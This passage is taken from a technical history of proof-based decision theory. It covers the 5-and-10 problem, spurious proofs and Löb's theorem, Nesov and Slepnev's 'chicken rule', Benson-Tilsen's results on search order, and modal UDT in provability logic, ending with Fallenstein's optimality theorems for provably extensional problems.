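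A maximizer is vulnerable to this problem because it has to compare actions. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best possible, but Fallenstein argues that the problem also affects a more modest kind of agent, a "meliorizer", which has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action does better. Suppose the fallback is to take the $10. If the agent proves that the $5 yields 5 and that the $10 yields 1, it takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is then vacuously true, as before, because the agent doesn't take the $10. Fallenstein adds that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to this case.

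### Is there a mistake in the proof?

PA proves only the material implication that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0. This is true because the agent takes the $5, even though taking the $10 wouldn't yield 0. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* therefore argued that the whole problem comes from using a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one, and that nobody should be surprised when this runs into limits. This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't provide a way to compute the counterfactual "if".

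Another objection to the money-optimizer version is that an agent that takes $5 over $10 has shown that it isn't a money-optimizer, so it should revise that belief rather than its view of which sum is larger. This is a fair answer to the informal story, but the formal derivation doesn't need the belief. It uses only the text of the two programs, and the agent's code determines what it does with the utilities it finds.

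*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises a more serious difficulty with how the argument uses Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. Short versions of the argument assume that if S is provable, the agent takes the $5. If the agent acts on whichever comparison it proves first, this holds only if no proof in favor of the $10 comes earlier. The agent can't establish that by appealing to the consistency of PA, because PA can't prove its own consistency. The assumption does hold if the agent looks only for a proof of S. But then the programmer has built an agent that can only take the $5 or search forever, so its failure is hardly interesting.

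The objection is correct about agents in general, and it identifies the same gap as Benson-Tilsen's starred steps. But some agents take the $5 without being designed to. The agent in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* first looks for a proof that the $5 is better, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. Its programmer would expect the search to fail, since the $5 is not better. Yet if S is provable and the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes both halves of S true. So PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, and the agent takes the $5. In Slepnev's example, the agent accepts a valid proof in favor of either action, and only the searcher is biased.

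*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* locates the fault in the agent's rule, which amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take the $5". Such an agent works like a program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. Nobody would adopt this rule if it were stated plainly, but it is hard to notice in the 5-and-10 problem because the agent appears to be comparing utilities.

One commenter, replying to the objection about Löb's theorem, conceded that the breakdown "is not at all inevitable" and that researchers usually have to alter an algorithm before they can test it in this way. The commenter saw the lasting question as how an agent that takes the $10 should picture the reasoning of an agent that takes the $5. The imagined agent has the same code and aims, so its reasoning must have differed somewhere, and the problem tests what a decision procedure assumes about that difference.

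### Limits and filters

Limiting the length of the proofs an agent considers is not enough to make it safe. The 2010 agent is safe because it goes through the whole list and takes the largest utility. An agent that has a limit but stops at the first suitable proof can still choose the worse action. Löb's theorem doesn't address proof length, but a bounded version of it yields the same conclusion when the limit is large enough.

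In the comments on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, one participant described an agent that checks the first 10^(10^100) candidate proofs and acts as soon as it finds one that favors either action. The commenter thought the agent would probably find the right proof first in a world as simple as this one, but that the risk of finding a spurious proof first would grow as the world became more complicated. Lowering the limit could make matters worse. In Slepnev's variant with the long computation, the spurious proof can be much shorter than the straightforward proof, so a limit between the two lengths would exclude the straightforward proof and still allow the spurious one.

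Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested ways to filter out spurious implications, such as rejecting an implication if there is a shorter proof that its antecedent is false. Slepnev replied that someone could adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so this test could also fall into a Löbian trap. He said any guarantee would depend on the exact order in which the agent goes through proofs, and "we have no idea how to talk formally about such things".

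Another suggestion was to trust an implication if one can prove it without looking at the agent's code. That test accepts both correct implications in the 5-and-10 problem. It is too strict for Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, because the agent has to examine its own code to discover that the predictor's program agrees with it.

A reader also proposed giving the agent a very small chance of acting at random, so that it could never prove that it won't take an action. Slepnev objected that this works only if all copies of the agent make the same random choices, which is unrealistic in cases like the prisoner's dilemma. If two copies that normally cooperate make their random choices separately, then when one randomly defects, the other will almost always cooperate. Defecting therefore appears to yield 3 points instead of 2, and the agent ends up reasoning as causal decision theory does.

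The model Slepnev presented in that post uses Nesov's chicken rule instead of filtering proofs. Under this rule, the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take, so a sound system never contains such a proof.

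## 2011 to 2014: A rule that stops the agent from ruling out its own actions

Nesov had worked out the chicken rule by April 2011, as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In December, Slepnev shared a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result there than it had for agents with a limit on proof length. Slepnev called the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers steer at each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

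The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has three steps. S stands for its formal system, for example PA:

```
A():
    1. for each action a: if S proves A() ≠ a, return a at once
    2. for each action a: find a u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u
       if some action has no such u, give up
    3. return the action with the largest u from step 2
```

The halting oracle replaces the limit on proof length. A program that searches for a proof of some statement by trying every possible proof in turn halts if and only if the statement has a proof, so the agent can learn whether a proof of any length exists by asking the oracle whether this program halts. The agent asks only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs even if the statement they try to prove mentions an oracle. This answers one reader's objection that a halting oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs,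 while A() and U() themselves call the oracle. S doesn't need to know much about the oracle. For Newcomb's problem, it only needs to know that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

### Two lemmas about Newcomb's problem

Take the three-line world program for Newcomb's problem, where 1 means taking only the second box and 2 means taking both.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

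The proofs are the same two short ones that the 2010 agent finds.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose S also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. U() can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. In step 1, the agent would then find an action that S proves it won't take, and would take it. S would have proved something false, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument works for action 2 and for any other utility.

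So if S is sound, step 1 finds nothing, step 2 finds exactly the two utilities in Lemma 1, and step 3 returns 1, which gets the agent the million. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the same reasoning gives a utility of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. In the 5-and-10 problem, it takes the $10.

Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. If S proves A() ≠ 1 and the agent then returns 1, S is unsound because it has proved a falsehood, but it is inconsistent only if it also proves A() = 1. That may require proving that the agent got past an earlier check, and therefore that S has no proof of A() ≠ 2. The absence of such a proof would imply that S is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem S can't prove its own consistency.

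A system that is consistent but unsound can mislead the agent. Let S be PA with the added false axiom □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent, and let the agent check action 1 before action 2. S proves that PA proves every statement. Since S extends PA, S also proves that S itself proves every statement, including A() ≠ 1. From the agent's code, S then proves that the first check succeeds, so that A() = 1 and therefore A() ≠ 2. But the first check actually fails, because S is consistent and has already proved A() = 1. The second check succeeds, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. One of Slepnev's readers showed that whenever there are two actions and S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, the agent takes whichever action it checks second.

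The agent can't prove Lemma 2 for itself. The lemma implies that some statements have no proof in S. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, S would have to prove its own consistency to prove the lemma, which it can't do. Proving that the agent takes one box therefore requires a stronger system. If S is PA, the standard axioms of set theory are enough, because they prove that PA is sound.

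This puzzled a reader, who pointed out that the stronger system proves A() = 1, therefore A() ≠ 2, and therefore that taking both boxes yields any sum you like. These deductions are correct but harmless, because the agent acts on what S proves, not on what an outside observer can prove about it. If a programmer gave the agent the stronger system as its S, the agent would still take one box, and the observer would then need a proof that set theory is sound.

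### What "optimal" means for this agent

Slepnev claims that the agent always returns the action that its formal system, S, proves to be optimal, if there is one. This notion of optimality is relative to S, and it doesn't require a separate account of which implications are "serious" and which are "silly", because the silly ones have no proofs when S is sound and the world is like Newcomb's problem. Although the agent is deterministic, S can't prove which action it will take.

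Nesov pointed out a further consequence in the comments. Since S never proves A() ≠ a, adding A() = a to S can't produce a contradiction, so each action has a consistent theory of what follows from taking it. In Newcomb's problem, the theory for taking both boxes includes U() = 1,000 and excludes every other payoff. Even an action the agent will never take now has definite consequences, which is much of what we want from a logical counterfactual.

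Nesov at first thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but soon became less enthusiastic. Someone could get similar theories by replacing the agent, everywhere it occurs in the world, with an equivalent program that S can't analyze. But they would first have to find every occurrence of the agent, including disguised copies, which was already the hard part. The chicken rule lets an agent make itself opaque without this search, but it doesn't help an outsider who wants to know what would have followed if a program without the rule had returned something else.

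The guarantee also covers only worlds where every action has a provable utility. In other worlds the agent reaches the second line of step 2, which originally told it to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Slepnev suggested that the worlds where the agent doesn't break down roughly match the informal class of fair problems, in which only the action affects the payoff, but he had "no strong argument" for using this as the definition. Games between players with different code or different payoffs often fall outside this definition. A reader proposed assigning zero utility to any action for which S can't prove a utility. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would run, but didn't want to call it optimal in worlds where some actions have no provable utility.

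Another reader wanted to remove the chicken rule and have the agent discard any action it can prove it won't take, then choose the best of the rest. With this change, if S proves that the agent will take a particular action, the agent discards all the others and takes that one, whatever its utility. Nesov compared this to predicting from the laws of nature what one will do instead of asking what one should do. Under the chicken rule, the agent takes an action if it can prove that it won't, so a sound S can't settle the choice before the agent compares utilities.

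### Versions without an oracle

No physical computer contains a halting oracle, and assuming one is a lot even in theory. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes a finite version of the rule. Nesov called it a "diagonal step" because it resembles the standard proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The agent treats its own formal system in a similar way, but needs to do so only until it has decided.

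The agent first searches all proofs up to slightly more than length 2L, where L is long enough to cover the straightforward proofs of what each action yields. If it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action, so in a sound system it finds no such proof. This rules out spurious proofs of length L or less, because combining one with the straightforward proof for the same action would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent doesn't take that action. The agent can then safely act on the first utilities it finds.

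The agent's programmer has to know L in advance. A reader pointed out that the length of this preliminary search is part of the agent's code, so lengthening the search might also lengthen the proofs about the agent and so increase L. Nesov conceded that this could happen, though not in Newcomb's problem, where the straightforward proofs don't depend on the agent's code. In general, the method needs a bound on L that still holds after the programmer has set the length of the search.

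Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, also from March 2012, removes the need to know L by reversing the order of the steps. The agent first searches until it has a proof of some utility for each action. It then sets L to the length of the longest of these proofs and looks for a proof shorter than 10^L that it won't take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest utility it found.

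Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem this agent found a proof that taking the $10 yields 0. A proof includes the statement it proves, and this statement mentions the world program, so L is probably larger than the length of that program's text. The straightforward proof that taking the $10 yields 10 would then be far shorter than 10^L. Combining the two proofs gives a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10. The second search would find that proof and the agent would take the $10, so the system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, the agent never finds the spurious proof.

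One reader asked why the limit had to be 10^L rather than L + 1. The smaller limit already catches any spurious proof that works by first proving that the agent won't take the action, and Slepnev thought it would probably be fine in practice. The larger limit makes it easier to prove that the agent behaves well. Nesov added that the larger limit gives a reason to prefer one implication over another. If the agent finds an implication with a proof of length L, a rival with a proof of length L + 10 would look about as natural. Under the larger limit, any rival needs a vastly longer proof, because the agent would "actively defend" the first one it found.

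The argument fails if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the straightforward one. That could happen in a world program with a long computation in one branch, like the one Slepnev used to show how a badly behaved searcher could arise by accident. The argument also depends on how the world program is written, so it may fail for another program that returns the same value. Slepnev didn't mind this, because two programs that return the same value can pose quite different decision problems. For example, "return 10" differs from a program that returns 10 because of what the agent did.

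A third approach keeps a time limit and needs no chicken rule. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (January 2012; "cousin_it" is Slepnev's username) addresses a gap in the oracle model. Step 3 compares utilities, but if they are arbitrary real numbers, no general procedure can tell whether two of them are equal, even with a halting oracle. The proposed agent instead spends a fixed time collecting proofs that an action yields at least some fraction u, then takes the action with the highest proven lower bound. The argument for the 2010 agent also applies here. If the proof system is sound, the agent gets at least that bound, so with enough time it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

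This agent must compare only lower bounds. A reader suggested also giving each action an upper bound and stopping once the ranges no longer overlap. But if the system quickly proved that the agent won't take just the second box, it could also prove that both bounds for that action are $0. The agent would compare this with the guaranteed $1,000 from both boxes and take both, which would make the first proof correct.

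The time limit is just as important. Suppose a more powerful oracle let the agent survey every provable lower bound at once, and the agent returned an error if there was no highest one. If PA proved that the agent returns an error, it would also prove that the agent takes none of the actions, and therefore every lower bound for every action. There would then be no highest bound, so the agent would return an error. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent returns an error. The agent therefore does so, however simple its world is.

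### What an agent without the rule does

These constructions show that the chicken rule is enough to make an agent choose well in simple worlds. In 2014, Benson-Tilsen showed that a certain kind of agent needs the rule, by working out exactly what such an agent does for any search order.

The agent works like the oracle agent that took the $5 in the 5-and-10 problem. For each action, it goes through a list of utilities and records the first one that the action provably yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The world's payoff depends only on the action, and PA can prove each action's true utility. For an action a, let u(a) be the true utility and f(a) the first utility on the agent's list.

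The agent records either u(a) or f(a), whatever the rest of the list is. If it records anything other than u(a), PA has proved two different utilities for a, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take a. PA then proves every implication about taking a, including the first one the agent asked about, so the agent records f(a).

Two definitions are enough to predict the choice, if we leave ties aside:

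- An action b *dominates* an action a if both u(b) and f(b) are larger than f(a).
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a larger true utility and no action with a smaller true utility dominates it.

**Theorem.** The agent takes the only safe action.

The proof uses Löb's theorem twice. Suppose first that b dominates a. If PA proves that the agent won't take a, the agent records f(a). It records u(b) or f(b) for b, and both are larger, so it doesn't take a. This reasoning uses only the agent's code and a few facts about the payoffs, so PA can carry it out:

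PA ⊢ □(A() ≠ a) → A() ≠ a.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ a for every dominated action a. Since PA is sound, the agent never takes a dominated action.

Suppose the agent takes an action k although another action i has a larger true utility. Because PA is sound, the agent has recorded the true utility u(k) for k. It must have recorded f(i) for i, since it would have taken i if it had recorded u(i), and f(i) must be smaller than u(k). If f(k) were smaller than f(i), PA could prove that if the agent provably doesn't take k, it records f(k) for k, which is smaller than f(i), so it doesn't take k. Löb's theorem would again give a proof of the false statement that the agent doesn't take k. So f(k) is larger than f(i), and k dominates i.

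The agent's choice is therefore safe. It is also the only safe action, because if there were two, the one with the smaller true utility would have to dominate the other, and a safe action can't be dominated in this way.

The theorem explains why the earlier oracle agent took the $5. Its lists started with 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. Taking the $5 therefore dominated taking the $10, because its true utility and its first listed utility were both more than 0. Now suppose that 10 is the best possible outcome and both lists start with 10. Taking the $5 no longer dominates, because its true utility of 5 is less than 10. The agent records 10 for the $10 in any case. It could take the $5 only if it had recorded that action's true utility of 5, but 5 is less than 10, so it takes the $10.

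| First utility tried for the $5 | First utility tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |
| 0 | 0 | $5 if it breaks ties in favor of the $5, otherwise $10 |

The last row follows from Benson-Tilsen's full definitions, which break ties by the actions' numbers. If both actions start from 0, which looks impartial, the agent's choice between $5 and $10 depends on this tie-breaking rule, even though the true payoffs differ.

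Suppose each list starts with a symbol ∞ that counts as larger than any real payoff. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would record ∞ for it and then take an action with ∞ recorded. PA would have proved that this action yields ∞, which is false. This can't happen in a sound system, so the agent records only true utilities and takes the best action. The ∞ serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, because it makes the agent prefer any action it has ruled out to one with a real payoff.

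Benson-Tilsen shows as a corollary that no other search order always succeeds if one must choose the order knowing only the actions and the possible outcomes. Take the action whose first listed utility is lowest, and suppose that some possible outcome y is higher than that utility. In a world where another action yields y, the other action dominates this one. The agent will then never take the dominated action, even if it yields far more than y. The only way to avoid this is to start every list with ∞, or with the best possible outcome if there is one.

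This proof assumes that some outcome is better than y, so the corollary is slightly too strong when there are finitely many outcomes. For example, with two actions and the outcomes 0, 5 and 10, an agent can start one list with 10 and the other with 5, and still always choose well if it breaks ties in favor of the action whose list starts with 5. Even in this exception, the agent must begin near the top.

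A more general result from November 2014 drops the assumption that the agent goes through lists. It covers any agent that learns about its world only by asking which utilities each action provably yields, and that reaches a decision for every consistent pattern of answers. If payoffs can be arbitrarily large and such an agent does as well as possible in every world that simply assigns a payoff to each action, then it must play chicken with each action in some order and afterwards take the best one. The reason is similar. If an agent wouldn't take an action on learning that it provably won't take it, Löb's theorem can give a proof that it doesn't take the action. Raising the payoff for that action, however high, then doesn't change what the agent does.

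### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen proved that these agents need the rule but was not content with it. One complaint is that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". This is hard to deny, since the rule works by ensuring that the agent's choice can't be predicted within its own formal system. But Nesov pointed out that the agent gives up only unconditional predictions. It can't prove that it will cooperate with its copy, but it can still prove that if it cooperates, the copy will too, which is all it needs to choose. Nesov also suggested that controlling an event might mean being unable to predict it by itself but able to predict it given one's own action.

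Still, an agent ought to be able to predict itself in some situations. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked what happens if the agent watches an exact copy of itself act in an identical situation. If the agent could add the copy's action to S as an axiom and prove that the two programs agree, it could prove that it won't take any other action. The chicken rule would then make it take another action, and the axiom would be false. So the rule protects the agent only if it never has this kind of information about itself, which a real agent might well come across.

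Benson-Tilsen also worried that an agent that could edit its own source code might delete the rule as unnecessary, since the rule never takes effect in a sound system. Deleting it would change what PA can prove about the agent, and with an unlucky search order the agent would then take the $5. The agent can't prove that the rule never takes effect, because this would imply that its system is consistent. That rules out one bad argument for deleting the rule, but doesn't show that the agent would keep it, a question Benson-Tilsen left open.

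The rule is also incomplete as Slepnev stated it, because step 1 doesn't specify the order in which the agent checks its actions. In March 2013, a LessWrong contributor showed that this omission can be disastrous when two agents meet in the prisoner's dilemma, even though no check ever succeeds. Suppose the agents are identical except that one first checks whether it provably won't defect, and the other first checks whether it provably won't cooperate.

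Adding the axiom □⊥ to PA gives the consistent but unsound system discussed earlier. The axiom implies that every statement is provable, so the system proves that each agent's first check succeeds. It therefore proves that the defection-first agent defects and the cooperation-first agent cooperates, and that they get 3 and 0 respectively. Because this system is consistent and proves everything PA proves, PA can't prove that defecting yields the defection-first agent anything other than 3, or that cooperating yields the other agent anything other than 0.

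If the defection-first agent found a utility for both its actions, it would defect, because 3 is the highest payoff in the game. Because PA is sound, it would really get 3, so the other agent would have to cooperate. But the other agent would cooperate only if 0 were the best utility it had found, and defecting always yields at least 1. So the defection-first agent can't find a utility for both actions, and it breaks down. Two exact copies would have cooperated. These two agents differ only in the order of two checks that never succeed, and a programmer could easily have chosen that order without thinking about it.

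*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* makes a broader criticism and calls the rule a "hack". It argues that the rule removes one contradiction without explaining how to construct a counterfactual, and that similar contradictions can return through facts that are merely correlated with the choice. Benson-Tilsen's theorem partly answers this by showing that the hack is unavoidable for agents with a provability oracle. Benson-Tilsen took this as a reason to look beyond such agents, even though the rule has no straightforward equivalent for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that doesn't automatically know everything its beliefs imply could be uncertain about its own action without needing such a rule.

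## 2014 to 2015: The agent restated in provability logic, and what was proved about it

The order of two checks that never succeed can determine whether an agent with the chicken rule cooperates or breaks down. Such details are easy to miss because every new agent and world needs its own argument about what PA can prove. In 2014, researchers at MIRI moved to a much smaller formal language, in which a computer can work out what is provable.

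The language came from a related project, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studied programs that read each other's source code before they play. Proofs about algorithms that call each other are usually "difficult and untidy" because they depend on exact limits on proof length. So the paper described each program by a formula of provability logic, which contains only letters that stand for statements, the usual connectives such as "and" and "not", and the operator □. Later that year, Slepnev did the same for updateless decision theory in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*.

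The translation works because an agent with a halting oracle bases its decision only on whether certain statements have proofs. Consider an agent that acts if it can prove that acting brings a good outcome, and otherwise does nothing. Let a be the statement that the agent acts and o the statement that the good outcome occurs. From the agent's code, PA proves

a ↔ □(a → o).

The code of the world program supplies a second equivalence, which is o ↔ a if the good outcome occurs exactly when the agent acts. Substituting a for o gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so the right-hand side is true and the agent acts. Other details of the two programs, such as the language they are written in, don't affect the result.

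Now suppose the good outcome occurs exactly when the agent does not act. Then o ↔ ¬a, and the agent's formula becomes a ↔ □(a → ¬a), which simplifies to a ↔ □¬a. So the agent acts if and only if PA proves that it doesn't. It is less obvious what this agent does, or whether the equivalence has only one solution.

### The logic and its fixed points

Logicians call the system GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms are the laws of ordinary propositional logic and all formulas of these two forms:

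- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules, which allow inferring B from A and A → B, and □A from a theorem A. The second axiom is Löb's theorem, stated as an implication inside the system. GL doesn't need a separate axiom for □A → □□A. To derive it, let B be the statement "A and □A". If A is true, then so is □B → B, because □B implies □A. So □A implies □(□B → B), which by Löb's axiom implies □B, and □B implies □□A.

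In 1976, Robert Solovay proved that these few principles are enough, in the sense that GL has a formula as a theorem exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* (2014) points out that one can therefore work in GL without remembering its axioms, by asking what PA can prove. GL also has a practical advantage over PA, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure that can tell, for every formula, whether GL proves it, while no program can tell, for every statement of arithmetic, whether PA proves it.

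Agents that reason about themselves also need self-reference, which GL handles with a theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975.

**Fixed-point theorem.** If every occurrence of p in a formula F(p) is inside a box, there is a formula H, not containing p, such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent.

Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is a solution of p ↔ ¬□p. The theorem gives a solution that doesn't refer to itself, namely ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. The condition about boxes is essential because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every formula is a solution of p ↔ p.

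An agent meets this condition because it relies on proofs about its world instead of running it, so its formulas mention outcomes only inside boxes. The world program may run the agent, so its formulas can mention actions outside boxes. Substituting the world's formulas into the agent's puts every mention of an action inside a box. A version of the theorem for several formulas at once then shows that every such agent has exactly one well-defined action in every such world.

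For a ↔ □¬a the solution is □⊥. PA therefore proves that the agent acts if and only if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent doesn't act, and it gets the good outcome. Slepnev also tried the same agent in worlds where o is always true or always false, and it missed the good outcome only in the world where no agent can get it.

### Working out what an agent does

One can find these answers mechanically on a chain of "possible worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, called levels here to avoid confusion with the agent's world. □A is true at a level exactly when A is true at every lower level. No level is below 0, so every statement of the form □A is true there, even □⊥. At level 1 and above, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at level 0. Likewise, □□⊥ is true only at levels 0 and 1.

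PA proves a formula without letters if and only if the formula is true at every level of the chain. Such a formula is actually true if and only if it is true at all levels from some point on. The low levels represent situations that PA can't rule out, such as its own inconsistency, but that don't hold.

We can solve a ↔ □¬a by working up from level 0. At level 0, □¬a is true, so a is true. At every higher level, □¬a is false because a is true at level 0, so a is false. □⊥ has the same truth value as a at every level.

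In a formula with k boxed parts, all values have settled by level k. Once □A is false at some level, it is false at every level above, so each boxed part can change its value only once. If two neighbouring levels agree on all the boxed parts, nothing changes after that.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the proof-based agent written in this logic. It needs a finite list of outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and a finite list of actions:

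```
A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves A() = a → U() = u, return a
    return a default action
```

Slepnev's original version collects all the provable implications and then takes an action with the best outcome among them, so it makes the same kind of choice. The agent needs a halting oracle to run as a program. But its formulas contain only one box for each pair of an action and an outcome, so a person can often work out by hand what it does.

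Soares and Fallenstein run the agent on the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. The outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent considers cooperating (C) before defecting (D). The two players always do the same thing, so C brings 2 and D brings 1. The agent first asks whether PA proves that C brings 3, then whether D brings 3, and then whether C brings 2. On the chain of levels, the answers are these:

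| Level | C → 3 provable? | D → 3 provable? | C → 2 provable? | The agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | C | 2 |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | D | 1 |
| 2 and above | no | no | yes | C | 2 |

At level 0 every answer is yes, so the agent stops at the first question and cooperates. At level 1 the only lower level is 0, where the agent cooperated and got 2. C → 3 is therefore false there, but D → 3 is vacuously true, so the agent defects. At level 2, C → 3 fails because of level 0 and D → 3 fails because of level 1, but C → 2 holds at both. The agent therefore cooperates at level 2 and at every higher level, so cooperation is its actual action.

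Level 1 shows why the search doesn't need a chicken rule. The spurious implication D → 3 is true at level 0 only because the agent doesn't defect there. Since 3 is the best outcome on the list, the agent acts on the implication at level 1 and defects, which makes the implication false from then on.

The same thing happens in general, for the same reason that Benson-Tilsen's agent is protected when all its lists of utilities start with the best one. If PA ruled out an action, the agent would take that action or another that provably leads to the best outcome. Since PA is sound, either it rules out no actions or the agent gets the best outcome on its list.

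Spurious proofs can therefore still exist, but they are harmless. A reader of Slepnev's post illustrated this with an agent that considers the better of two actions first. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent first checks whether taking the $10 yields 10. PA proves that it does, and that the agent stops there. So PA proves that the agent takes the $10 and not the $5, and from this it proves that taking the $5 would also yield 10, but by then the agent has already made the right choice.

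So modal UDT can sometimes predict its own action, which an agent with an explicit chicken rule never can. If it considers the $5 first, it still takes the $10, but PA no longer proves this, because at level 0 the agent takes the $5.

If GL proves two formulas equivalent, one can replace the other anywhere, even inside a box. So the table above stays the same if the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma is a different program, as long as PA proves that it always returns the same action as the agent.

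### What makes a decision problem fair

Slepnev's informal condition for a fair problem was that only the agent's action should affect its payoff. Fallenstein turned this into a definition. Write P(a) for the outcome of a decision problem when an agent's action fills the slot a. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In an extensional problem, any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, so a fixed table assigns one outcome to each action.

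The condition holds if the world program uses the agent only by running it, so that a never occurs inside a box in P(a). Newcomb's problem is therefore extensional when the predictor runs the agent's code, and so is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

A world can fail the condition even if it doesn't reward any particular source code. Suppose it pays an agent only if PA *proves* that the agent takes one box. One agent always takes one box. Another takes one box if PA is consistent and two boxes otherwise. Both in fact take one box, but PA can prove this only of the first agent, since it can't prove its own consistency. The world therefore pays only the first agent, although both take the same action, so the problem isn't extensional.

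### A fair problem that defeats a given agent

No decision theory that can be written in this form, including modal UDT, does as well as possible on every extensional problem. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone had argued informally that each decision theory has a fair problem on which it does worse than some simple rival, and Fallenstein made the argument precise in provability logic.

Let T be any decision theory that reasons about its world through proofs, and let the agent choose between left and right. The "evil" problem for T is this:

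```
U():
    if A() = the action T takes in this problem, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The world program refers to itself, because T's action depends on the problem T faces. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an action exists and is unique. Once that action is fixed, the world program uses A() only by running it, so the problem is extensional. If T goes left, every agent that goes left gets 5 and every agent that goes right gets 10, so T gets 5 while a program that always returns "right" gets 10.

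When T is modal UDT, the agent and the built-in copy always match, so the agent can never get 10, just as a player can never get 3 against its copy. If the agent considers the left action first, it goes left at level 0 of the chain, right at level 1, and left from level 2 on, as before. The agent therefore goes left, and the true table assigns 10 to the right action. PA can't prove this assignment, because it would have to prove that the copy goes left, and the copy goes right at level 1.

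A commenter suggested that the difficulty would disappear if the agent could choose at random in a way the world couldn't observe. But drnickbone's original argument covered this case. The problem can have three or more actions, with the reward on the one T is least likely to take. With three actions, T then takes the rewarded one at most a third of the time.

Another objection is that the rival wins only because of extra computation. To do better than modal UDT, an agent needs the result of a particular calculation, which the problem makes slightly too hard for modal UDT. If modal UDT were given the result, it could do just as well. On this view, the evil problem reveals a gap in the agent's knowledge rather than a flaw in how it decides. Fallenstein's positive results support this view by showing that the right additional axiom always closes the gap.

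### Adding a true axiom

GL describes provability in PA, but it can also describe provability in PA with an extra axiom φ. PA+φ proves a statement P exactly when PA proves φ → P, so □(φ → P) expresses that P is provable in PA+φ. Each φ therefore gives a version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+φ.

**Theorem (Fallenstein 2014).** For every provably extensional problem there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem.

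For the proof, let φ be the problem's table, the statement that lists each action's outcome. Let a* be the best action and u* its outcome.

1. By extensionality, any agent that takes a* gets what the table assigns to a*. So PA+φ proves A() = a* → U() = u*.
2. The agent therefore stops at the pair (a*, u*) at the latest.
3. If it stops earlier, at a pair (a, u), it takes a. PA+φ is sound, because φ is true, so the agent really gets u.
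4. The search goes from best to worst, so u is at least as good as u*. No agent can do better than u*, so the two are equally good.

The axiom in this proof nearly gives the agent the answer, so the theorem is less impressive than it sounds. Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* assumes less. For any rival decision theory T and any extensional problem, if φ is true and PA+φ proves which action T takes and what outcome it gets, then modal UDT with this φ does at least as well as T. By extensionality, PA+φ proves that modal UDT would get T's outcome by taking T's action. The search stops at that pair unless it has already found one at least as good. The agent therefore needs to know only how a rival would act and fare, which fits the view that its failures come from a lack of knowledge.

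Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that the axiom needn't mention the problem. The formula □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, is true only at levels 0 to n − 1, so its negation, ¬□ⁿ⊥, excludes exactly those levels. Every formula without letters keeps the same truth value from some level on, so if n is large enough, PA with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ correctly proves or disproves the formula. For n = 1 the axiom states that PA is consistent. For n = 2 it states that PA + ¬□⊥ is consistent, and so on. Each of these axioms is true, because PA is sound. A sufficiently strong consistency axiom therefore makes modal UDT optimal on any given extensional problem. Fallenstein checked that the result also holds for a version with an explicit chicken rule.

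The evil problem for the basic agent needs n = 2, because the copy goes left at every level from 2 on. PA with ¬□□⊥ proves that the copy goes left, and therefore that going right yields 10, so modal UDT with this axiom goes right and gets 10.

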